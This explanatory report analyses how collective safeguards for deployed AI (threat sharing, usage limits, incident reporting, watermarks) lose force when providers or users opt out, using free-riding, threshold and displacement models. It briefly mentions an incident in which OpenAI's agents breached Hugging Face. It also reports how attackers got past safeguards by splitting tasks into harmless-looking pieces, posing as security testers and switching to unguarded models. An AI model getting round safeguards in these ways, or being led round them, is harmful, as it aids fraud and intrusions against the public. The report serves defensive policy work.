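# Collective safeguards for deployed AI and how they hold up when some opt out

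## What collective safeguards are and who can opt out of them

A collective safeguard is a protective measure for AI systems already in use whose effect depends on several providers or users applying it. A provider is an organisation that offers an AI model or a service built on one, such as OpenAI or a travel agency with a chatbot on its website. A user is anyone who sends requests to such a service. Typical examples of collective safeguards are sharing threat information between providers, limiting who may use a model and how much, and reporting incidents.

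The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management initiatives as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. By its count, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. It also estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even a small gap in a safeguard can leave a great deal of use uncovered.

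A provider can run many protections alone. When a developer trains its model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes, the refusal works on that model whatever other companies do, and the developer can test and repair it without consulting anyone. A list of accounts that have tried to extract such recipes is more useful when companies share it. A list kept by one company only helps to stop the same people from returning to that company, but if ten companies pool their lists and act on them, the shared list helps to stop those people at all ten.

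Whether a measure counts as collective depends on its aim as much as its technique. A daily cap on requests is a single-provider measure if it is meant to keep servers from overloading. If the same cap is meant to deny an attacker a large volume of help, it achieves little when the attacker can open a second account with a competitor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that one company's strong security measures give limited protection while its competitors deploy vulnerable systems.

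### The path of one request

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI supply chains, uses the example of several competing travel agencies that add an AI chatbot for customer relations. Suppose a user asks one of these chatbots for fifty messages that imitate a bank's fraud department. The agency's application adds its own instructions and sends the text to the model provider, which runs the model on servers rented from a cloud host. The answer returns by the same route. Each of these companies can act, but each has different information.

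| | Monitoring | Usage limits | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (the travel agency) | Sees the user's account, session and payment details | Caps messages per user, restricts the chatbot to travel questions, closes accounts | Alerts the model provider to abuse |
| Model provider | Sees requests and answers from all the applications it serves, often without the user's name | Caps requests per application, checks customers' identity, reserves some capabilities for approved customers | Notifies authorities of serious incidents, shares lesser signals with other providers |
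| Cloud host | Sees who pays, how much computing they use and their network traffic, but normally not the text | Refuses or suspends a customer | Alerts the provider to intrusions into the host's systems |

The agency knows who its user is but sees only its own chatbot. The model provider might notice six applications producing the same imitation of a bank but be unable to tell whether one person is behind all six. If the user moves half the work to a chatbot that runs on a competitor's model, neither provider sees the full volume. The roles can also overlap. Microsoft, for instance, sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and monitors their use there itself.

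Monitoring and usage limits act before or during use, while incident reporting happens afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an association of six large AI developers, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a public authority once an event meets set criteria. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. The brief assigns most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to voluntary sharing. An agency that catches the fifty messages before anybody sends them could therefore share what happened, but probably would not have to report it. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to report, and a narrow duty suits them, but its worry that very broad criteria would bury the serious cases is reasonable.

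In practice, much still depends on whether companies are willing to disclose incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

### Five ways of opting out

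A participant is a provider or user who applies the safeguard in practice. An opt-out is any way of not taking part: declining to join, leaving, obtaining an exemption, or joining but not complying. This definition is broad because any of these can allow misuse.

Meta is the clearest example of a holdout, a provider that never joined a safeguard. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported eight days later that Meta would not sign. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, and Meta was still not among them.

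The word describes a company's relation to one safeguard, which is little guide to its conduct elsewhere. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and takes part in its information-sharing agreement. In July 2026 it also announced that it would sign a different EU code, on the labelling of AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). By contrast, Microsoft and Amazon signed the general-purpose code, but Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that they attended the launch of a White House accord on AI without signing it. A company can also accept only part of a safeguard. xAI signed only the general-purpose code's chapter on safety and security, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

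Members that do not comply are harder to identify. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 of those companies against them. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. For securing model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, the average was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that keeps a commitment without disclosing it loses points, as does one that does nothing. No better record exists because, as the paper points out, nobody set up a mechanism to monitor implementation. By contrast, the signatories of the 2026 White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

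Even a well-documented case can be hard to judge. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI, a signatory of the general-purpose code, had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The EU's AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not specify clearly how serious an incident must be, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the rule.

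Providers permit some gaps. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes how approved customers can have the company stop storing their prompts and the model's answers for human review of possible abuse. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to ask for this, but an exempt customer's traffic loses part of the monitoring that applies to other customers. Microsoft still appears as a participant in every public list.

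Users can also opt out without permission. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in attacks on about thirty organisations. The operators divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the activity and the company banned the accounts, but the evasion had given the group enough time to break into a small number of its targets.

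Developers can't see how people use copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots for criminals, both called WormGPT. One was built on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. A provider that finds such a chatbot running through its own service can close the account, but it can't shut down a copy of Mixtral on someone else's computer. Mistral AI has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it still can't monitor copies that people downloaded earlier, so open-weight models can leave a gap in collective safeguards even when their developer takes part.

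### Why coverage means use and not companies

Coverage is the share of the relevant use that falls under the safeguard. It can differ greatly from the share of companies that take part. If nine of ten providers join a scheme to detect and block requests for help with fraud, and the tenth carries 40% of the risky use, participation by company is 90% but coverage is at most 60%.

The other opt-outs lower the figure further. Out of every 100 risky requests in this market, 60 go to the nine members. Suppose customers with an exemption send 6 of these, and another 9 go to a member that signed but never applied the safeguard. The safeguard then applies to 45 requests. If users get a third of those through by disguising their purpose, the scheme blocks 30. The organisers could still truthfully announce that nine out of ten providers had joined. Someone whose request is blocked may also try the tenth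 provider. This is called displacement, where blocked misuse moves to a provider or model without the safeguard, and it would reduce the benefit again.

Which use is relevant depends on what the safeguard is for. A provider with 5% of all traffic can have 40% of the risky traffic, because people whom the other nine turn away look for a service that will accept them. Market share is therefore a poor substitute for coverage, and it overstates coverage when the holdout is small and permissive. The share of risky traffic is a better measure but harder to obtain, because members can examine their own traffic but have to estimate the tenth provider's share from outside.

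The number of companies that sign a code can be a poor measure of how much AI use it covers. The European Commission listed 28 signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code in April 2026 and 21 in September, with eight names removed and one added. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both lists, and those removed were small firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the share of model use under the code probably hardly changed. Meta's signature would very likely add more coverage than the return of all eight.

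### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from other parties' safeguards without maintaining one's own. It is possible because much of a safeguard's benefit goes to parties other than the one maintaining it. If nine providers drive a fraud ring out of business, the tenth also faces fewer fraudsters, whether or not it contributed.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI risks as strategic games, contains an invented scenario with two providers, OrionAI and NovaMind, that are negotiating an informal standard against abuse. Each must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them. From OrionAI's side the outcomes rank as follows:

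- If both enforce, both lose some lucrative but risky customers and malicious use falls sharply, a solid result.
- If only OrionAI enforces, those customers go to NovaMind, the risk to the world stays high, and OrionAI carries the costs. This is its worst outcome.
- If only NovaMind enforces, OrionAI collects the profitable customers and still benefits from its rival's strictness. This is its best outcome.

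Loosening is therefore the better choice whatever NovaMind does. It leads to the best result instead of a solid one if NovaMind stays strict, and avoids the worst result if NovaMind is lax. NovaMind can reason the same way, and then neither enforces the standard they were negotiating. This conclusion follows from the payoffs assumed in the scenario. It would weaken if customers avoided lax providers or a regulator fined those providers.

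A disaster would also hurt the provider that caused it, so even a selfish company has some incentive to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why that incentive is likely to be too weak. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but most of the loss would fall on its competitors, so each firm has reason to take less care than the industry needs.

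The same incentive exists throughout the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* analyzes a theoretical market in which both the model provider and the firms that build on its model can invest in safety, but only those firms bear the cost of accidents. A travel agency, for example, can improve its own chatbot or pay the provider for additional safety training. If that training goes into a model that all the agencies share, agencies that paid nothing also get the safer model, so each has a reason to let a competitor pay.

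Some parties opt out for reasons other than free riding. Kaplan's stated objection to the EU code was legal, and a hospital that seeks an exemption from monitoring is usually concerned about its patients' records. Stated reasons can hide more self-interested motives, but the distinction still matters because a subsidy or penalty may persuade a free rider to take part, while a hospital needs monitoring it can lawfully accept.

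Anyone designing a collective safeguard, considering joining one or judging its results therefore needs to know what kind of safeguard it is and how much participation it requires. They also need to know how much protection is lost when some parties opt out, and what would keep it working despite that.

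## Which safeguards a majority can maintain

The damage from an opt-out depends on how the participants' contributions combine. If nine of ten providers count the frauds they find on their services, researchers get most of the total. But if those nine refuse to serve a determined fraudster, the fraudster can go to the tenth and may lose only a few minutes.

Economists have studied this difference for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually treated the supply of such a good as the sum of individual contributions, and described two other rules, under which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. If the strength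 of the city wall depends on the builders' total work, every builder adds something. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the height there matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest may count.

Neither paper covers a fourth rule, under which contributions achieve little until they pass a certain level. This rule is needed for harms that spread from one system to the next.

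### Four ways contributions combine

In these formulas, xᵢ is the contribution of provider i, n is the number of providers and X is the resulting protection.

- Additive safeguard: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Each participant adds to the total, as when every provider closes the fraudulent accounts on its own service.
- Threshold safeguard: X = B if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and otherwise X = 0. T is the level the group has to reach and B is the benefit once it does.
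- Weakest-link safeguard: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The protection is only as good as its least protected point.
- Best-shot safeguard: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). One good contribution, such as a reliable method of detecting a new kind of attack, protects everybody once its owner shares it.

Suppose five providers contribute 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6 units of effort, and the threshold is 35.

| Safeguard | All five take part | One provider with 6 leaves | The provider with 9 leaves |
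|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Threshold (T = 35) | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Weakest-link | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Four of the five providers can maintain at least three quarters of the additive safeguard and nearly all of the best-shot one, but none of the weakest-link one. The threshold safeguard would still work after either departure if T were 25, so its organisers must estimate T before they can tell how many members it can lose.

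Many real safeguards lie between these rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum as extreme cases. It also analyses "weaker link" goods, where low contributions count for more than others but don't determine the outcome alone, and "better shot" goods, where the same is true of high contributions. Suppose one of the providers with an effort of 6 cuts it to 1. The average falls to 6.2 and the minimum to 1, while the harmonic mean, one possible in-between measure, falls to 3.2. The harmonic mean might describe a case where an attacker finds the weak provider some of the time.

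### How much providers contribute

The rules also affect how much effort providers put in. In Varian's model, provider i values a working safeguard at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and P(X) is the probability that the safeguard works. The provider adds effort until the expected benefit of another unit equals its cost, so that vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ.

Suppose P(X) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so each further unit of effort helps less than the last. A provider acting alone would then stop at a reliability of 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ. If five providers each pay 1 per unit and value the safeguard at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, they would stop at 90%, 88%, 83%, 75% and 50% respectively.

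If the safeguard is additive, the provider with the most to gain does all the work and the group gets 90%. The other four contribute nothing because going further isn't worth it to any of them, although 97% would be best for the group. If the safeguard is weakest-link, the least interested provider stops at 50% and nobody gains by doing more, although 83% would be best for the group. Lower levels can also persist, since a provider that expects the others to do little has no reason to exceed them.

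Hirshleifer found that public goods fall short of the best level by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added up, as is usual, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can leave the work to others, because a single lapse reduces everyone's protection, including that of the person responsible. In Varian's model the shortfall disappears when all providers have the same costs and values, but this helps little in a market with one indifferent provider, as the 50% above illustrates.

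Varian shows that when providers' costs differ, additive safeguards become more reliable as the number of providers grows, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. Weakest-link safeguards become less reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include a provider for which the work is expensive.

Protection also depends on whether providers act in turn or all at once. If they act in turn and can see earlier choices, a weakest-link group settles on the highest level of protection that its least interested member will support. An additive group can end up with less protection than if everyone had acted at once, because the first provider can contribute nothing and leave the work to the rest. Early public commitments therefore suit weakest-link safeguards better than additive ones.

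### The threshold for harms that spread

Malware that copies itself between computers is a natural case for the threshold rule. In June 2026, researchers showed that AI models running locally can power spreading malware (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

Let R0 be the number of systems that each infected system infects when none has protection. If R0 is 3, one infection leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. Now suppose that a share p of systems has a safeguard and that the safeguard stops a share e of the infections that would otherwise reach them. Of the R0 infections, R0 × p would hit protected systems, and the safeguard stops R0 × p × e of these. Each infected system then infects

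R = R0 × (1 − p × e)

others. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which requires

p > (1 − 1/R0) / e.

With R0 = 3 and e = 0.8, the threshold is 0.667 / 0.8, or 83%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what share of a population needs to be vaccinated.

Small differences in coverage around this threshold have large effects. At 90% coverage, R is 0.84, and ten infected systems cause about 53 further infections before the outbreak dies out. At 70% coverage, R is 1.32, and the same ten systems lead to about 160 new infections in the tenth round, with the number still rising.

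A bare majority is seldom enough. If a safeguard blocks 80% of infections (e = 0.8), 51% coverage stops only malware with an R0 below about 1.7, and stopping malware with an R0 of 5 requires the safeguard on every system. If R0 is 3 and the safeguard blocks only 60% of infections, the formula gives a required coverage of 111%. Even full participation would then fail, so the organisers should improve the safeguard before recruiting more members.

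The formula assumes that infected systems reach others at random and that few systems are infected so far. In practice, unprotected systems may be clustered. If 10% of systems lack protection and most of them belong to customers of one cloud host, malware that spreads mainly within that host's network can infect a growing number of systems there, even though 90% of all systems are protected.

A party may also be willing to join only if enough others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies cases where one party's precautions can't protect it from another's carelessness. Its best-known example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also carries bags transferred from airlines that may not have screened them. The more careless partners the airline has, the less it gains from its own screening.

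Five providers with connected systems face a similar choice. Suppose a provider without protection has a 20% chance of a direct breach that costs it 100, and protection removes this risk for a price of 12. Each other unprotected provider also has a 20% chance of passing a breach on to it. If all the others have protection, buying it saves 20 on average. If k of the others are unprotected, the saving falls to 20 × 0.8ᵏ, because a breach may still arrive through one of them. The saving is 12.8 with two unprotected and 10.2 with three. No provider therefore buys protection when none of the others has it. But if two providers buy it first, perhaps with a subsidy, it becomes worthwhile for each of the other three. Whether the group then lasts also depends on what its members would gain by leaving.

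### When an adversary chooses the unprotected point

The coverage formula averages over protected and unprotected systems, which makes sense for malware that spreads without regard to which systems are protected. If an operator gives the malware a list of unprotected systems, each infection can still lead to three more at 90% coverage. One infection that triples ten times becomes about 59,000. Coverage no longer stops the outbreak from growing, but it still limits the damage because the malware eventually runs out of unprotected systems.

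The same problem affects safeguards against misuse. Suppose four of five equally popular providers block 90% of requests for help with fraud and the fifth blocks none. The safeguard is additive against a person who picks a provider at random, who succeeds 28% of the time, because each new participant lowers that rate. But a person who knows about the fifth provider succeeds every time. Against that person the safeguard is weakest-link, and adding participants doesn't help as long as one provider stays outside and the person can find it.

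If the fifth provider joins, both people succeed 10% of the time on a single attempt. Someone who tries all five still has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Full participation therefore doesn't fix a weak safeguard, and the providers would also have to notice repeated attempts across their services.

Few real users are so well informed. Some give up when a provider blocks them, and others find the holdout only after a long search or get worse help there, so the total loss depends on how many blocked users move and how well they do afterwards. Varian's treatment of adversaries, in which the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, suggests why even modest obstacles can matter. If effort is a greater burden for the attacker, relative to what each side stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort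 to deter it. If effort is a greater burden for the defender, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. A petty scammer may be in the first position, while a state-backed group is more likely to be in the second.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Marks on AI-generated images and videos are one of the few collective safeguards whose adoption outsiders have tested. A mark is a signal that software can read, such as a note in the file's metadata or a faint pattern in the pixels (a watermark). A viewer benefits only if the generator adds the mark, the mark survives copying, and the platform reads it and shows a label.

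*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators by making at least two images with each and searching the files, documentation and available code for marks. It found marks for 19 generators (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 services. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs build watermarks into some of their models, but many services based on the two companies' models produced images without watermarks. Others relied on metadata alone, which anyone can remove.

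The 38% is a share of services, not images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Canva were among those that marked their output, so the share of images with a mark was probably higher, but the study did not measure it.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that enter the market from that date, while older systems have until 2 December to comply. Deployers, who use such systems under their own authority, must visibly disclose deepfakes (realistic fabrications that a viewer could take for genuine) unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity.

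Rijsbosch and his co-authors pointed out in 2025 that the marking duty applies to finished systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the underlying models. Open-source systems are not exempt, but a small app maker may have to add a mark that the model's developer could have built in more easily and robustly.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, the voluntary labelling code that Meta said it would sign, works like the code for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the underlying duty and must show case by case that their own measures are adequate. Early compliance looks patchy. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 providers in August 2026 and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them, although Indicator read EU and Californian law as requiring one. Only one of the detectors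 it found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

Platforms have a looser duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and lists deepfake labels as one optional measure. Two audits tested what platforms do in practice. In early 2026, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

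| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, early 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The audits used different files, so the columns don't measure a trend exactly. Still, in September Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used, which suggests it had improved. The four platforms together labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although freely available tools could detect marks in 15 of the 17 files. TikTok labelled neither of the files from OpenAI. The platforms also removed most of the original marks during processing, so a video downloaded from one of them and posted elsewhere may no longer carry them.

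A mark also works only if the platform can recognise it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for news media, notes that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. If generators mark 80% of AI images and platforms label 61% of the marked ones, viewers see a label on only 49% of all AI images. A platform that can recognise AI content without a mark depends less on the generators. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and the share of posts with labels was sharply higher for uploads from July onwards, though other changes may have contributed.

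### What a missing mark tells a viewer

As marks become common, people may start to treat unmarked items as genuine. Bayes' rule, which calculates how evidence changes a probability, shows how far this is justified. Let a be the share of all items that are AI-made and m the share of AI-made items with a mark. If no genuine item carries a mark, the probability that an unmarked item is AI-made is

a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)].

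Suppose half of 1,000 items are AI-made. If 80% of the AI-made items are marked, 100 of the 600 unmarked items are AI-made, so an unmarked item has a 17% chance of being AI-made. If only 38% are marked, 310 of the 810 unmarked items are AI-made, and the chance is coincidentally also 38%. Before looking for a mark, a viewer would put the chance at 50%. A missing mark is therefore useful evidence when coverage is high but weak evidence when it is low.

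The calculation treats all AI-made items alike, but people who want to deceive can use a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks afterwards. Suppose 20 of the 500 AI-made items are deceptive, all of them unmarked. Raising the marking rate among the other 480 from 38% to 80% cuts harmless unmarked AI items from about 298 to 96. All 20 deceptive items remain unmarked, and their share of unmarked items rises from 2.4% to 3.2%. A viewer who has learned to trust unmarked items is then easier to fool. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and their co-authors cite earlier research in which labels could increase belief in misleading, unlabelled AI content.

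Their own data fit this concern. They searched the four platforms for politically sensitive terms such as "war" and "flood" and checked a sample of the results by hand. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they identified (33%) had a platform label. Labels were more common on AI content found through terms such as "madewithai", where creators had less to hide. With only 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost a half, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Marks are an additive safeguard for people who want to know how much of what they see is AI-made, but a weakest-link safeguard against a careful forger.

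### How to classify a safeguard

A safeguard can fall into different classes for different purposes, so it is best to classify each purpose separately.

1. Write down the harm and what the safeguard should do about it. "Learn from incidents" and "count incidents" are separate purposes even if the same form serves both.
2. Imagine that one average participant leaves. If the protection falls roughly in proportion, the safeguard is additive. If it disappears, the safeguard is either weakest-link or a threshold safeguard that was only just above its threshold. If little changes, it may be best-shot or a threshold safeguard with room to spare.
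3. To tell the remaining cases apart, imagine that several more leave. A best-shot safeguard survives as long as one good contributor shares its work, while a threshold safeguard fails at some point. If even a small holdout is enough to defeat the measure when everybody else takes part, it is weakest-link.
4. Ask whether an adversary can find and use the unprotected point at little cost. If so, treat the safeguard as weakest-link for that adversary, whatever the earlier steps suggested.

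Usage limits cap a person's total use across providers only if every provider has one. If five providers each allow 100 messages a day, one person with an account at each can send 500. If one provider drops its limit, the total has no ceiling, however strict the other four are. The other four limits may still slow down people who use only one of those services.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Class | What a majority can achieve |
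|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | Discover a new method of attack | Best-shot | One capable provider is enough if it shares the discovery and the others act on it |
| Threat sharing | Recognise a campaign spread thinly over many services | Threshold | Enough participants must pool their data for the pattern to stand out |
| Account bans | Remove casual offenders | Additive | Each participant stops some of them |
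| Account bans | Exclude a determined offender | Weakest-link | Little, if a holdout offers similar help |
| Usage limits | Slow down users of a single service | Additive | Each participant slows down its own users |
| Usage limits | Cap the total help one attacker can obtain | Weakest-link | Little, if one suitable service has no limit |
| Incident reports | Learn how a failure happens | Best-shot | One thorough report can help everybody |
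| Incident reports | Count incidents | Additive | A partial count, which can mislead if the missing reports differ from the rest |
| Content marks | Show how common AI-made content is | Additive | Each generator and platform that takes part makes the picture more complete |
| Content marks | Expose a deliberate forgery | Weakest-link | Little, if the forger can use an unmarked generator or remove the mark |

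## Estimating how much protection opt-outs remove

A safeguard's class shows whether it can survive an opt-out. To decide whether a particular holdout is worth pursuing, or whether a partial scheme justifies its cost, organisers also need a rough figure for the protection that remains. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- c is the coverage.
- d is the share of covered attempts that the safeguard stops.
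- s is the share of stopped misusers who go elsewhere.
- g is how well the substitute serves them, where 1 means as well as the service that stopped them.

The harm averted per attempted misuse is then

c · d · (1 − s · g).

A result of 1 would mean that the safeguard prevents all the harm, and 0 that it prevents none.

### One hundred attempts

If 100 people attempt fraud, with c = 0.9 and d = 0.8, 90 of them reach a participant, and participants stop 72. If all 72 give up, the safeguard averts 72% of the harm.

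If half of the 72 blocked people then try a holdout (s = 0.5), and its model lets them do 90% of the damage they had planned (g = 0.9), they cause as much harm as 36 × 0.9 = 32.4 fully successful attempts. The safeguard therefore averts the equivalent of 72 − 32.4 = 39.6 attempts, or 0.40 per attempt. If all 72 switch to a holdout whose model is just as useful to them (s = g = 1), the safeguard averts no harm, although the participants can still truthfully report that they blocked 72 attempts.

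In the earlier example of nine providers out of ten, the scheme blocked 30 of 100 risky requests, so c · d was 0.30. If half of the blocked users then find a substitute that is 90% as good, the scheme averts only about 17% of the harm.

The estimate leaves out people who never try because they expect to fail, so it can be too low. It can also be negative if a ban drives someone to a tool that suits them better, perhaps because nobody monitors it. In that case, g is above 1 and the ban does more harm than good.

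### Which parameter to improve

The table gives the harm averted after a ten-point improvement in one parameter, starting from c = 0.9 and d = 0.8.

| Starting point | Harm averted now | c rises to 1.0 | d rises to 0.9 | s falls by 0.1 | g falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement (s = 0) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Already zero | 0.72 |
| Partial displacement (s = 0.5, g = 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
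| Full displacement (s = g = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Without displacement, organisers should recruit members or improve the safeguard, and raising the lower of c and d by a point adds more protection than raising the higher one. With partial displacement, they gain most by keeping stopped users from moving, for instance by warning other participants about them. With full displacement, recruiting members and blocking more attempts achieve nothing unless they also make the substitute worse or harder to reach. Ten points on one parameter can be much harder to gain than ten on another.

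Recruiting a holdout often adds coverage and removes a substitute at the same time. In an example with five equally large providers and equally good models, organised misusers always move on when a provider stops them (s = 1), and each participant stops 80% of attempts. As long as one provider stays outside, g is 0.9, so each new member averts only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 of the harm, and four members together avert 0.064. When the fifth joins, the best remaining substitute is an older open-weight model, and g might fall to 0.6. The share of harm averted would then rise to 0.32. A holdout's importance therefore depends on both its share of the risky use and how good a substitute it offers.

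### How many attempts participants stop

An attempt should mean a person's whole project, such as a fraud campaign, because blocking a single request may only delay it. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. The figure comes from developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. If the ten tries were independent, each would have succeeded only about 7% of the time. A provider could then report that it stops 93% of tries, although a person who makes ten has an even chance of getting through, so d is 0.5 for that person.

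The estimate should also account for how early a provider stops an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Anthropic could count both as disrupted, but a ban after the theft prevents only what the criminals would have done next. If an operation would have done its damage evenly over ten weeks and the provider ends it after three, it should add 0.7 to the count of stopped attempts instead of 1.

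Some banned users also come back. OpenAI has reported that "Stop News", a probably Russian influence operation, returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Such returns lower d because the user is still using a participant's service.

An average for d can hide large differences between participants. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between providers' leading models. Someone stopped by one participant may therefore succeed with another, without needing a holdout, and organisers have to include that possibility in g. A misuser can also use a weakly guarded model to help defeat a well-guarded one, so a single weak provider can lower d for the others.

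### How many misusers go elsewhere

Providers' threat reports are the most direct evidence that misusers switch or combine services. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the actors behind them increasingly appeared to use several models. It describes three examples:

- The "Stop News" operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model.
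- A cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.
- An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, under the name "A2Z".

Only the A2Z case looks like displacement, because the actor appeared on Anthropic's service after OpenAI banned it, but it may have been using both services all along. "Stop News" and the phishing group seem to have divided their work between models. A ban takes away only one of several tools such groups already use.

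No provider can work out s from its own records, because each sees only its own share of an actor's activity. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use a specific model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. When OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer, it could not verify what the person did outside its platform. A provider can't tell whether a banned user has given up or opened an account elsewhere.

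The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical misuse. State-backed groups and professional criminals have the skill and motive to move, so an estimate based on them would be too high for ordinary users. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that harms such as AI-enabled scams are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are is still limited.

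Participants could obtain a lower bound on s by comparing records. If they find that 30 of 200 banned actors reappear at another participant within three months, s is at least 0.15. The comparison would miss people who moved to a holdout, ran an open-weight model on their own computer, or returned under an identity nobody recognised.

Criminologists have studied the same problem for much longer. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. Out of 574 observations, 26% showed some displacement and 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target. Thirteen studies made it possible to compare the crime a measure prevented with the crime it moved to other places. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller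 than the reduction from the measure.

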